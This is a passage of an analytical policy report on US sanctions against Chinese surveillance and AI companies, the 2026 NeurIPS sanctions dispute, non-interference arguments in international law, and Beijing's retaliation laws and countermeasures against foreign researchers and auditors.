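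By then Chinese surveillance equipment was becoming harder to buy in the United States. The head of the FCC said in October 2025 that large online retailers had removed several million listings for prohibited Chinese electronics, according to the wire report *US Tightens Restrictions on Chinese Telecom Gear*. A dealer notice quoted in an online forum thread, *NDAA update*, gave 31 December 2025 as the last day to buy Dahua products in the country. In August 2026 two large distributors agreed to stop selling both brands in Nebraska, according to the state Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI*.

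Hikvision has confirmed that it will stop supplying surveillance cameras to the American market, according to Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2 December 2026). The trade magazine added that Hikvision was not necessarily leaving the American security business altogether, and that federal restrictions had already severely limited what it could sell.

The FCC based its bans on Congress's judgement about American security, not on the treatment of Uyghurs. Human rights evidence may have made politicians more willing to support the bans, but Hikvision would have faced a procurement ban without it. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the company's American losses that Washington would have shut it out whatever researchers found in Xinjiang.

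### Effects on the companies

Despite losing American customers, Hikvision remains the world's largest video surveillance company, with more than 57,000 employees and business in over 180 countries, according to Memoori's *Hikvision 2026 Outlook* (2026). The table shows reported revenue, in billions of yuan, for three of the companies listed in October 2019.

| Company | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
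| Hikvision | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| Dahua | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| SenseTime | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Hikvision's revenue grew by 60 per cent in the five years after its listing, but most of that growth came before 2022. Its net profit fell from 16.8 billion yuan in 2021 to 12.0 billion in 2024. Dahua has barely grown since 2021.

It is hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to sanctions. *Hikvision at a Crossroads* (2025), an announcement for a market research report, attributed it to American sanctions, shrinking government contracts and new competitors, including smartphone brands. Chinese local governments had less money to spend on cameras after the pandemic and the property slump, which would have hurt a company selling mainly in China even without sanctions.

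Hikvision's sales abroad were about 26 billion yuan in 2024, or 28 per cent of its total sales, and more than 70 per cent of those foreign sales came from developing countries, according to GMT8 Press' *U.S. Conducts Broad Removal of Millions of Chinese Electronic Products*. Rich countries therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the company's total sales, so even losing the whole American market would reduce its sales by only a few per cent.

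Other rich countries have not all followed Washington. In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business on national security grounds, TRT World reported. By contrast, Hikvision (2026) announced that one of its camera series obtained a certificate under the EU's cybersecurity scheme in July 2026. The certificate covers how secure the cameras are against attack, not how the Chinese police use them.

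SenseTime changed more than the camera makers did. Its revenue from "smart city" projects, which include surveillance systems for local governments, roughly halved in 2022. By 2024 generative AI brought in more than 60 per cent of its revenue. Sanctions may have encouraged the change by making the old business embarrassing abroad, but its customers there were mainly Chinese authorities with strained budgets. The worldwide rush into chatbots would have been a good reason to change course even without sanctions.

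The companies also had time to adjust their supply chains. Hikvision roughly doubled its inventories during 2019, the year of its listing, so it had stock to use while it looked for parts that did not need an American licence. Chinese manufacturers can now supply much of what a camera network requires. A listing that would have seriously disrupted production in 2019 is therefore likely to do less damage today, at least for ordinary cameras. Advanced chips for training AI are harder to replace.

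### Whether surveillance declined

The American measures were meant to discourage repression, or at least to stop American technology from contributing to it. Both goals are different from reducing Hikvision's profits.

Police purchases were growing very fast before the first listings. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, based on some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, shows that the number of surveillance-related notices rose by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019. This count is crude, since one notice may cover a few cameras and another a whole city, and some of the growth may reflect better publication of records. Still, any assessment of the sanctions' effect has to account for the fact that the build-up was already far advanced.

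Kondi's 2026 C4ADS dataset is the best evidence on what happened afterwards. Kondi matched purchasing records with corporate records to trace equipment from the police bureau that ordered it, through the seller, to the manufacturer. The study covered Tibet, often described as the prototype for this kind of policing; Xinjiang, where the authorities expanded it; Hong Kong, which has a nominally separate legal system; and Inner Mongolia, which researchers have studied much less. Kondi chose places where surveillance has affected people especially severely, so the dataset does not give a national average.

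Kondi found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology, which identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. Hikvision and Uniview, both under US sanctions, remained major manufacturers of the equipment. The police mostly bought through Chinese distributors, especially the country's three largest telecommunications companies.

This explains how the police can avoid much of the effect of export controls without smuggling. If a county police bureau orders a camera network from a state telecommunications company, and that company buys cameras Hikvision made from Chinese parts, no American exporter takes part in the sale and BIS has no licence to refuse. Kondi concluded that growing domestic production limits the reach of controls on named manufacturers, and called for measures aimed at distributors and end users.

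Some foreign technology still gets through. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* found that Chinese police bodies obtained American products through routes such as third-party companies and local subsidiaries, and that police in Xinjiang used American hard drives. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a study of data centres in the region, recommended adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List and introducing post-shipment checks on sensitive exports to regions with documented atrocities. Xinjiang's data centres still had to be compatible with American technology, according to C4ADS's summary of the study, *Data Centers, Global Technology, and China’s Surveillance Infrastructure in the Uyghur Region*.

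None of this evidence suggests that surveillance declined. Sanctions may still have made it more expensive or slowed some projects, but nobody can observe how much the police would have bought without them. Even a drop in new orders would not show that sanctions had reduced surveillance, since a region that has finished installing its cameras can run them for years without buying many more. Washington also had the narrower goal of limiting American companies' part in the system, which it has probably reduced but has not ended.

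The research on data centres gives Beijing a more specific reason for caution than the older research on cameras did. C4ADS regards data centres as the least scrutinised part of the surveillance system in Xinjiang, and it wants Washington to act on its findings. Frontier AI models are also trained in data centres. An inspector looking for a large training run would not necessarily visit the buildings that hold police records, but both kinds of site could have the same operators and suppliers.

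### Listed companies that build language models

BIS added SenseTime and iFlytek to the Entity List in 2019 for enabling surveillance in Xinjiang. Both have since moved into large language models, with SenseTime releasing SenseNova in April 2023 and iFlytek releasing Spark a month later. A listing applies to a company whatever it makes, so the 2019 listings now restrict the two companies' work on general-purpose AI as well, without BIS having to change them.

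The size of that restriction is uncertain. Since October 2022 Washington has controlled exports of the most advanced AI chips to every company in China, so SenseTime would have trouble buying them even without the listing. The listing adds a presumption of denial for more ordinary American goods and software. iFlytek has trained its models on Huawei chips and advertises its independence from American suppliers.

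That independence has drawbacks. After a visit to Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that Chinese practitioners put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the international leaders. Engineers also spend a lot of time adapting models to Huawei's chips. According to the report, frontier training in China still relies largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware that companies access through partners abroad.

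Other AI developers are on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Two months after adding Zhipu, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that works on large models, again citing China's military modernisation. Zhipu still went public in Hong Kong a year after BIS added it to the list, so the designation did not cut it off from investors.

These cases suggest that human rights concerns may not be the main risk a Chinese AI laboratory faces from disclosure. A laboratory with no police customers could still be listed if inspectors found that it worked with the military. For SenseTime, which has a history in surveillance and also builds general-purpose models, the human rights and military concerns are hard to separate.

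### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the sanctions on Chinese AI companies caused a quarrel among scientists that had little to do with what the US government required. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important meetings in AI research. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

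The foundation that runs the conference is based in San Diego and must obey American sanctions law. On 23 March it published a handbook that said it could not accept submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to the Treasury's sanctions search tool. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explained that the tool covers more restrictions than the conference was obliged to apply. The tool included Megvii and CloudWalk, and Huawei and SenseTime also appeared to be shut out. These companies were on the Treasury's investment list, which stops Americans from buying their securities but does not forbid anyone to review their papers.

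The organisers apologised on 27 March, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and changed the link. They clarified that the restriction applied only to the Treasury's list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). That list is used for asset freezes such as those of July 2020. Companies on the investment list could take part after all.

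The correction did not end the boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would spend the money on Chinese conferences or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped recognising papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements, and it kept to this position after the apology. The China Computer Federation joined the call for a boycott.

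Objections also came from outside China. The Transmitter reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a sanctioned institution, refused to review papers before the policy changed and welcomed the clarification. Chinese researchers risked more by ignoring the boycott. One who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Others were undecided because they had co-authors in several countries.

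In 2019 the engineering publisher IEEE had similarly restricted Huawei researchers, then backed down after protests. In both cases an American organisation went further than the law required, and the Chinese reaction was to the broader restriction. The NeurIPS dispute is therefore good evidence of how far a listing's effects can spread, but poor evidence about deliberate US policy towards Chinese scientists.

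CAST still accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Weeks later, 16 of CAST's affiliated societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance that opposed "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", CoinGeek reported. The quarrel suggests that an outside body with technical aims could quickly lose Chinese cooperation if it operated under American law, even if it corrected an honest mistake within days. An AI inspectorate would face this problem even if its staff never looked at policing.

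### Requests for removal from the lists

Chinese complaints about the lists have become a negotiating demand. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the request Graylin and colleagues heard most often was to remove companies from American sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Tariffs had become less of a grievance. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified, but Huawei was not part of the request because it had accepted internally that its status was permanent.

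This account is useful but limited evidence of government policy. It comes from private conversations with unnamed people, and company employees have their own reasons to make delisting sound like a national priority. The two companies named as lobbying are best known for online services, not police cameras, and Tencent's complaint concerns a Defense Department list of companies with alleged military ties. The account does not show that Beijing is asking Washington to lift sanctions on Hikvision or SenseTime.

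Graylin, who wrote this part of the account, favours a conditional trial in which Washington would remove a small number of companies in non-sensitive businesses from the list. Graylin argues that this would require little of Washington and would be easy to verify and reverse. It would also signal good faith to Beijing at a time when Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would keep any agreement. If the companies had to meet conditions to stay off the list, Washington would have a way to check on them, which it lacks while they are listed and have little reason to cooperate.

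Sceptics reply that the trade would be lopsided, because a company that comes off the list gains access to American technology while Beijing would offer mostly goodwill. Chinese authorities were also reportedly considering limits on exports of their own advanced models, so they might use the kind of restriction they want Washington to drop. Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives but thinks a trial would still be better than the present situation. Graylin sees a more serious objection in the United States' lack of officials to carry out such an arrangement and political support to sustain it.

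The claim that a trial could be reversed is mostly convincing for the Entity List, though Washington could not recover chips or software delivered in the meantime. Starting a trial would be harder, because the committee's voting rules make it easier to list a firm than to remove one.

A trial with a surveillance supplier would be riskier and more informative than one with an online retailer. To show that it had stopped supplying police in Xinjiang, Hikvision would probably have to open its sales records, including sales through distributors, to American officials or an independent auditor. If Beijing allowed that in return for removal, it would be evidence that Chinese leaders accept scrutiny of domestic surveillance when the reward is large enough. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might be protecting police secrets or might doubt that Washington would keep its promise.

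## Why Beijing calls sanctions interference, and how it retaliates

Beijing's objection to Xinjiang-related sanctions has changed little since October 2019, when the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Geng Shuang answered questions about the first entity listings at three briefings in a row. Pieced together from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcripts, the argument is as follows:

Premise 1: Xinjiang is China's internal affair, and no other country has a right to interfere there.

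Premise 2: The alleged human rights abuses do not exist, and Washington made them up as a pretext.

Premise 3: Washington's real aim is to disrupt counter-terrorism in Xinjiang and hold back China's development.

Conclusion: The sanctions are interference in China's internal affairs, and Washington must withdraw them.

Most of the argument rests on Premise 1. On 9 October Geng told reporters that any restriction over Xinjiang was interference "no matter what pretext is used", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. By that standard, the sanctions would be interference even if every allegation were true. This matters for the channel hypothesis. If Beijing objected only to false allegations, it might welcome outsiders who could establish the facts, but Premise 1 gives it no such reason to let them in.

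### The three premises

An obvious objection to Premise 1 is that the 2019 listing regulated American goods. What American companies may export is as much an internal affair of the United States as policing in Xinjiang is of China. Beijing could give a better reply than Geng did by pointing out that US export rules also cover resales between Chinese companies inside China. But that reply doesn't cover the original sale by an American exporter, which is the main thing a listing restricts.

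Premise 2 is the weakest. Police software, court statistics and OHCHR's findings all count against it, and some of that evidence comes from the Chinese state. On 10 October Geng responded to American criticism by saying that nearly one thousand foreign diplomats, international officials and media staff had visited Xinjiang (Chinese Foreign Ministry). Geng also said that more countries supported China's measures than criticised them. This was true among governments that took a position. At the UN later that month, 54 countries backed China and 23 criticised it. But the number of governments supporting China is poor evidence of what happened inside the training centres, and hosts choose what visitors see on official trips.

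The companies had a fairer complaint. *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed* (Ma and Wang, 2019) reports that all eight said Washington had offered no facts to support its accusations. BIS published only a one-sentence reason, which supports their complaint. Hikvision added that it had spent the past year talking to American officials about their concerns, and that punishing it anyway would discourage other companies from communicating with the US government. Hikvision had an interest in looking cooperative, and the talks were not inspections. Still, it drew a lesson close to that of the channel hypothesis, that openness towards Washington does not protect a company from being listed.

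Beijing has more evidence for premise 3, which concerns motives. Washington has restricted advanced chips for all Chinese companies since 2022, regardless of their human rights records. It has also suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce, which makes export controls look like bargaining tools. But 20 of the 28 entities listed in October 2019 were police bodies, which don't compete with American companies. Washington has also listed companies from friendly countries on similar grounds, such as the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in 2021.

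The forced-labour list is just as mixed. On 31 July 2026 Washington added 43 Chinese companies to it, the largest single expansion so far. The Chinese embassy said the aim was to suppress industries in which China has an advantage, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026). That could explain why aluminium and lithium producers were added, but it is less convincing for Chacha, which sells sunflower seeds, or Synear, which makes frozen dumplings.

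Even if Premise 3 is true, the conclusion does not follow. A country can refuse to sell chips to a rival just to slow it down, without trying to change how it governs its people. Containment is a different complaint from interference, though Chinese statements usually make both.

### Non-interference in international law

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council orders enforcement measures. It does not directly address what one state may do to another. The rule against intervention between states comes from customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as legally binding. In 1970, the General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights.

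China prefers to cite the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which it first agreed to in a 1954 treaty with India about trade with Tibet. The principles are mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They do not define interference, so they do not settle whether an export restriction is interference.

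The leading judgment on that question is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The case was mainly about American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that an intervention is unlawful if it meets two conditions:

1. It bears on a matter that the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.
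2. It uses coercion to influence that decision. The Court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

Arming and training the contras clearly met both conditions. Nicaragua also complained that the United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, in May 1985, imposed a total trade embargo. The Court said it could not regard these economic measures as a breach of the customary rule. A state is generally free to stop trading with another unless it has committed by treaty to continue.

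An entity listing is much milder than a total embargo. If Washington could lawfully stop all trade with a small, poor country, it is hard to see how a licence requirement for 28 entities in a huge economy could be unlawful coercion. But the judgment leaves room for argument, because the Court dealt with the economic measures in a few lines, and some lawyers think severe enough sanctions could meet the test. The 2020 asset freezes also went further than a refusal to sell, since they affected property that people already owned and exposed non-American banks to penalties for some dealings with the targets.

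The Court did find the embargo unlawful for another reason, which was that it broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. China's best legal case may also be that a treaty was broken. World Trade Organization rules prohibit most export restrictions, with exceptions that include national security, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint under those rules against American chip controls. A trade complaint depends on the treaty's terms, so China would not have to prove interference in its internal affairs.

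Human rights treaties weaken China's case on the first condition, that the matter be domestic. An international court held in 1923 that a matter can stop being purely domestic when a state takes on international obligations about it. China joined the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1981 and the convention against torture in 1988. It thereby promised other states not to discriminate against minorities or torture prisoners, so it can no longer claim that such conduct is purely its own business. China also joined the consensus at a 1993 UN conference in Vienna that the protection of human rights is a legitimate concern of the international community.

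China signed the main covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so its treaty commitments on privacy, the right most relevant to surveillance, are weaker than those on discrimination. Beijing can also cite the Nicaragua judgment, in which the Court said that where conventions protect human rights, monitoring should take the form those conventions provide. Beijing could therefore argue that complaints about Xinjiang belong before UN committees, not in American export policy.

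That argument is less persuasive because China has opted out of the World Court's jurisdiction under both conventions. It also applies less well to sanctions, because the Court was rejecting the use of force in the name of human rights. If the United States is free to stop selling chips to a police force for no reason at all, it doesn't need a treaty to authorize stopping because of how the police treat people.

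Under existing case law, Beijing's conclusion is probably wrong for entity listings, though it has a stronger complaint about American rules that apply to sales inside China. Chinese officials and state media use "interference" much more broadly than the Court did. The Global Times editorial *No need to show courtesy to the enforcers and accomplices* (2026) called Human Rights in China, a private group in New York, a habitual offender in interfering in China's internal affairs. The legal rule binds only states, so a private group cannot break it by publishing reports. In the Chinese usage, though, collecting and publishing information can be interference even without coercion.

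### Unilateral sanctions and double standards

Beijing also objects that US sanctions are unilateral. In September 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it opposed unilateral sanctions that lack UN authorisation and a basis in international law, according to Global Times' *China opposes US secondary sanctions under new Russia-Iran law* (2026). Many developing countries share this view, and the General Assembly regularly passes resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures" over Western opposition. But China has a veto in the Security Council, so if sanctions needed the council's approval, China could block any against itself.

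China's sanctions are unilateral too. Many of its formal sanctions are retaliation, as Beijing would say, but not all the economic pressure it applies is. After the Nobel committee honoured the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, Norway's salmon exporters had trouble selling in China, although the Norwegian government does not choose the winner. South Korean shops and tour operators lost business in 2017 because Seoul had agreed to host an American missile-defence system. In 2020 China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal after Canberra called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Lithuania's exports to China collapsed after it let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021.

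Beijing often attributed these restrictions to food safety or dumping, or denied them, which makes them harder to judge than an American listing with a published reason. But several of them put pressure on foreign policy and defence, which a state may decide freely under the Nicaragua judgment. More recently, the Chinese Commerce Ministry urged Japanese businesses to press their government to correct its "mistakes" over Taiwan, according to a headline in Global Times (June 2026). Asking foreign companies to lobby for a change in their own country's policy is very similar to what the ministry accuses Washington of doing.

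Reporters raised the same problem at the briefing of 8 October 2019, minutes after Geng had condemned the United States for restricting Chinese companies over Xinjiang. The general manager of the Houston Rockets, an American basketball team, had expressed support for protesters in Hong Kong, and Chinese state television had just stopped showing the league's games. When a reporter asked whether China was using its commercial influence to manipulate free speech, Geng answered that nobody could expect to cooperate with China without understanding Chinese public opinion. Geng added that the league knew very well "what it should say and do next".

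Beijing's conduct fits the principle that foreigners must stay out of China's affairs better than the principle that no country should use trade to influence what people in another country do. The two answers are consistent under the first principle, since Xinjiang and Hong Kong are both Chinese territory, but much harder to reconcile under the second.

### The retaliation laws

In 2019 Beijing had few legal tools for answering an entity listing. Geng promised "resolute and forceful measures", but when a reporter asked about China's planned list of unreliable entities, he could only say that it was still going through internal procedures. The Commerce Ministry issued the rules for the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020. The rules let the ministry bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China if they harm the country's interests or cut off Chinese partners for non-commercial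 reasons. The ministry first used the list in February 2023, against two American arms makers that had sold to Taiwan. In February 2025 it added PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting Xinjiang cotton.

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) next issued blocking rules, the *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation* (2021). They apply when a foreign law stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. If American rules prevented a Japanese supplier from selling to a Chinese company, for example, the Chinese company would have to report this to the ministry within 30 days. The rules do not cover an American exporter's refusal to sell to Hikvision, because no third country is involved. They therefore address the part of American policy that China has the better legal argument against.

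The most important measure is the National People's Congress' *Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2021), passed less than three months after the coordinated Western sanctions of March 2021. Article 2 repeats the Five Principles. Article 3 gives China a right to retaliate when a foreign state uses its own laws to contain China, imposes discriminatory restrictions on Chinese people or organisations, and interferes in China's internal affairs. The law turned a diplomatic complaint into a legal ground for freezing assets, refusing visas and banning transactions.

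Article 4 lets Beijing list anyone who takes part "directly or indirectly" in making or carrying out the foreign measures, and Article 5 lets it extend the penalties to their spouses, immediate relatives and senior managers. A researcher whose report helped justify an entity listing could count as an indirect participant.

Private companies can also use the law. Article 12 forbids anyone from carrying out a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions against Chinese parties, and lets the injured party sue. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime* describes a case before a maritime court in Nanjing. A Chinese engineering company had built and delivered part of an offshore oil vessel for a Swiss customer. The US Treasury then sanctioned the Chinese company, and the customer withheld the last payment. The court warned the customer about the consequences of helping to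 enforce foreign sanctions. The customer asked Washington for a licence, the two sides settled, and the Chinese company was paid. The solution still involved American permission, so the Chinese law did not simply override the sanctions.

Rules that took effect in March 2025 made retaliation easier. Article 3 of the State Council's *Provisions on Implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* lets the authorities act against foreign organisations and individuals that "assist" or "support" conduct endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The 2021 law already had a similar clause near the end, but the new rules put it next to interference as a main ground for retaliation. Officials therefore no longer need to show that a foreign state has interfered. The rules also let them cut a listed party off from Chinese data.

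Two decrees followed in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) considers them mostly a consolidation and selective expansion of existing tools. Decree 834 protects supply chains. Decree 835 deals with foreign laws that reach too far, and Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* explains how it works:

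- The Ministry of Justice first decides whether a foreign measure is "improper". It considers international law, the foreign state's connection with the conduct it is regulating, and the harm to China.
- If the measure is improper, the ministry can order people not to comply with it.
- Other departments can put those who promote the measure or help carry it out on a new Malicious Entity List.
- Chinese parties who lose money because somebody complied can sue for damages, even if the defendant has no business in China.

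Official commentary again describes foreign extraterritorial measures as interference in China's internal affairs. But Decree 835 also asserts China's right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with the country. Supply-chain investigation rules from June 2026 let the Commerce Ministry conduct on-site inquiries abroad, according to *On the Measures for Security Investigations of Industrial and Supply Chains* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body. Beijing is building powers similar to the American ones it condemns. It could defend this as reciprocity, but then its complaint would be that only Washington has had such powers until now.

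China has already enforced the new rules over an issue other than Xinjiang, a European Commission investigation into subsidies, according to Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security*. After the Pentagon updated its list of alleged Chinese military companies, China used older powers against American companies. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 China put ten American entities under export controls and excluded 46 from government procurement.

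### Sanctions on researchers

Beijing was punishing foreign researchers before it had an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. On 22 March 2021, within hours of the EU's sanctions over Xinjiang, it sanctioned ten Europeans and four organisations. Most of the ten were politicians, but two were scholars: Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who uses Chinese government documents to study the camps in Xinjiang, and Björn Jerdén, who ran a China research centre in Stockholm. The organisations included the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, then Europe's largest research institute on China. The Foreign Ministry accused those it sanctioned of spreading "lies and disinformation". Four days later it sanctioned British targets, including Joanne Smith Finley, who studies the Uyghurs at Newcastle University.

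China's sanctions barred the think tank MERICS and two scholars, including Zenz, from entering China and doing business with it. This probably changed little for Zenz, who worked from documents abroad, but MERICS lost access to the country it studied. In April 2025 Beijing lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament, which had refused to consider an investment agreement with China while the sanctions were in force. Beijing announced no similar relief for MERICS or the two scholars. This may be because the Parliament had something to offer in return, a simpler explanation than Beijing caring more about researchers than politicians.

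The 2021 list is weak evidence that Beijing sees information as the source of sanctions, which is the second link of the channel hypothesis. The list mixed researchers with politicians who had called for sanctions. Beijing accused them all of lying about China, so it might have punished them simply for criticising it.

In December 2023, China's Foreign Ministry sanctioned Kharon, an American company that sells research on sanctions risks, along with its head of investigations and a former C4ADS researcher. The ministry publicly justified the penalties by saying that Kharon had long collected sensitive information about Xinjiang and supplied "so-called evidence" for American sanctions.

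### Restrictions on data

China has also made information harder to get from abroad. After two data laws came into force in late 2021, Chinese companies stopped giving foreign customers identification signals from ships near the coast, and the number of signals available in Chinese waters reportedly fell by 45 to 90 per cent. In 2023, after the internet regulator set new requirements, the data companies Wind, Qichacha and TianYanCha restricted foreign access to records of who owns Chinese businesses. *Auditing the Auditors*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, gives both examples. In spring 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Researchers have found that some government procurement websites no longer open from abroad.

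In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank studies had helped prompt these restrictions by using public Chinese records to write about sensitive subjects such as military-civil fusion. If the report is right, Chinese officials had noticed that open data was informing foreign governments' policies, but the subject that bothered them was the military.

Other motives could explain some of the restrictions. Ship signals are useful to foreign navies, and China applies its data laws to all kinds of information, including medical records and maps. The restrictions have also been uneven, since Kondi could still collect police purchasing records in 2026.

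Article 13 of Decree 834 adds another risk for people who gather information inside China by restricting the collection of supply-chain information. Squire Patton Boggs warns that this could affect foreign companies' routine human rights checks. Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction* reads the article more narrowly, as a reference to existing data and security laws that does not ban ordinary audits. This reading seems closer to the text, but auditors in China have to worry about how the police interpret the law. Data and counter-espionage laws are vague enough that a company may give up a legal audit.

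### The countermeasures of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, five days after the 43 companies went on the forced-labour list, the Commerce Ministry banned everyone in China from dealing with six American organisations. The ministry's order, which the Shenzhen bulletin reprints, accuses all six of "assisting and supporting" unlawful American sanctions over Xinjiang. Each does a different part of the work of finding out where goods come from:

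| Organisation | Work |
|---|---|
| Applied DNA Sciences | Tests cotton to establish its origin |
| Stratum Reservoir | Analyses isotopes, which also reveal where a material came from |
| Altana Technologies | Maps supply chains from trade and company records |
| Responsible Business Alliance | Runs an audit programme for factories |
| Verité | Researches labour conditions |
| Human Rights in China | Campaigns on human rights |

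Steptoe observes that Beijing targeted the organisations that tell companies which suppliers to drop, rather than the companies that drop them. That is a fair description of the August order, but it is less true of Chinese policy as a whole, since the ministry had listed PVH the year before over the company's own purchasing decisions.

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, explained the reasoning more openly than the ministry did. It argued that the American government imposes sanctions with the help of partners, including data platforms, certification agencies and human rights organisations. It complained that Altana used AI to trace Chinese supply chains for US customs officers. The editorial closely matches Beijing's choice of targets, though it is not a government decision.

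Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) called the group's own listing "a blatant act of retaliation". The Commerce Ministry also described the whole package of measures as a response to American restrictions, but called it necessary and "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

Perhaps the ministry chose small research and campaign groups because punishing them would do little harm to China's economy, whatever it believed about the role of information. Beijing could have answered the forced-labour listings by punishing Apple or Boeing, but that would have put Chinese people out of work, whereas few people in China depend on Human Rights in China for their living.

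The Responsible Business Alliance does not fit that explanation. Foreign electronics companies use its audits to decide which Chinese factories to buy from. According to Steptoe, the day after the order, a Chinese industry association told mineral companies to stop all audits, payments and data submissions connected with the alliance, and warned that this could disrupt new orders and existing contracts. Beijing accepted a cost to Chinese exporters in order to stop an American organisation from collecting information in Chinese factories. The association's warning suggests that this cost was easy to foresee, though Beijing may have underestimated it.

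The other measures announced that day had nothing to do with Xinjiang. The ministry also banned dealings with Compliance Testing, a laboratory in Arizona, for helping the FCC with its restrictions on Chinese electronics. The certification authority suspended factory inspections that agencies in the United States carried out for Chinese certifiers. A commentary reprinted in the Shenzhen bulletin said one aim was to stop Americans from using site visits to obtain sensitive technical data, such as power inverter firmware. The commentary came from a trade-compliance outlet, so it may not reflect official thinking, but it shows that people who advise Chinese exporters see inspections as a possible way for Washington to collect intelligence.

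Together, the Kharon case and the August order are good evidence for the second link. Beijing treats the people who supply information as part of the sanctions process, and has said so in official statements. But the evidence is mostly about cotton, minerals and electronics, and neither the August order nor the data restrictions singled out research on surveillance or AI. The closest case involving AI is TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out who made them and has examined Huawei's AI processors. The Commerce Ministry put it on the Unreliable Entity List in October 2025, plainly because of concerns about technology rather than policing.

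Beijing seems to have learned to expect Washington to use any detailed information about Chinese companies against them, whether it concerns forced labour, military links or the origin of a component. That lesson is therefore broader than the channel hypothesis requires.

Steptoe's analysis also suggests that retaliation has limits. Factory auditors need Chinese businesses to let them in, so a ban stops their work. Altana builds its maps largely from shipping and customs records held outside China, so it can continue without cooperation from anyone there. As China restricts access on the ground, outsiders will rely more on sources it does not control.

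### The suspensions of November 2026

Three months later both governments were extending a truce. On 9 November 2026 Beijing announced that it would keep several measures suspended until 10 January 2027, the date to which Washington had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, lists the Chinese measures:

- an additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods, with a 10 per cent tariff remaining in force
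- special port fees for ships with American links
- export controls on 16 American entities
- restrictions on 11 American entities on the Unreliable Entity List

Chinese companies can apply for permission to deal with the entities in the last two groups, and the Commerce Ministry has said it will approve applications that meet its requirements. On 24 November the ministry also extended a separate suspension of its near-ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). American industry needs these materials for semiconductors and other products, so the suspension was one of Beijing's more valuable concessions.

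Meanwhile, on 7 November, the Commerce Ministry condemned American sanctions on two Chinese companies over their dealings with Cuba. The ministry called the sanctions a violation of international law and reserved the right to respond, as reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). But two days later it extended its own suspensions.

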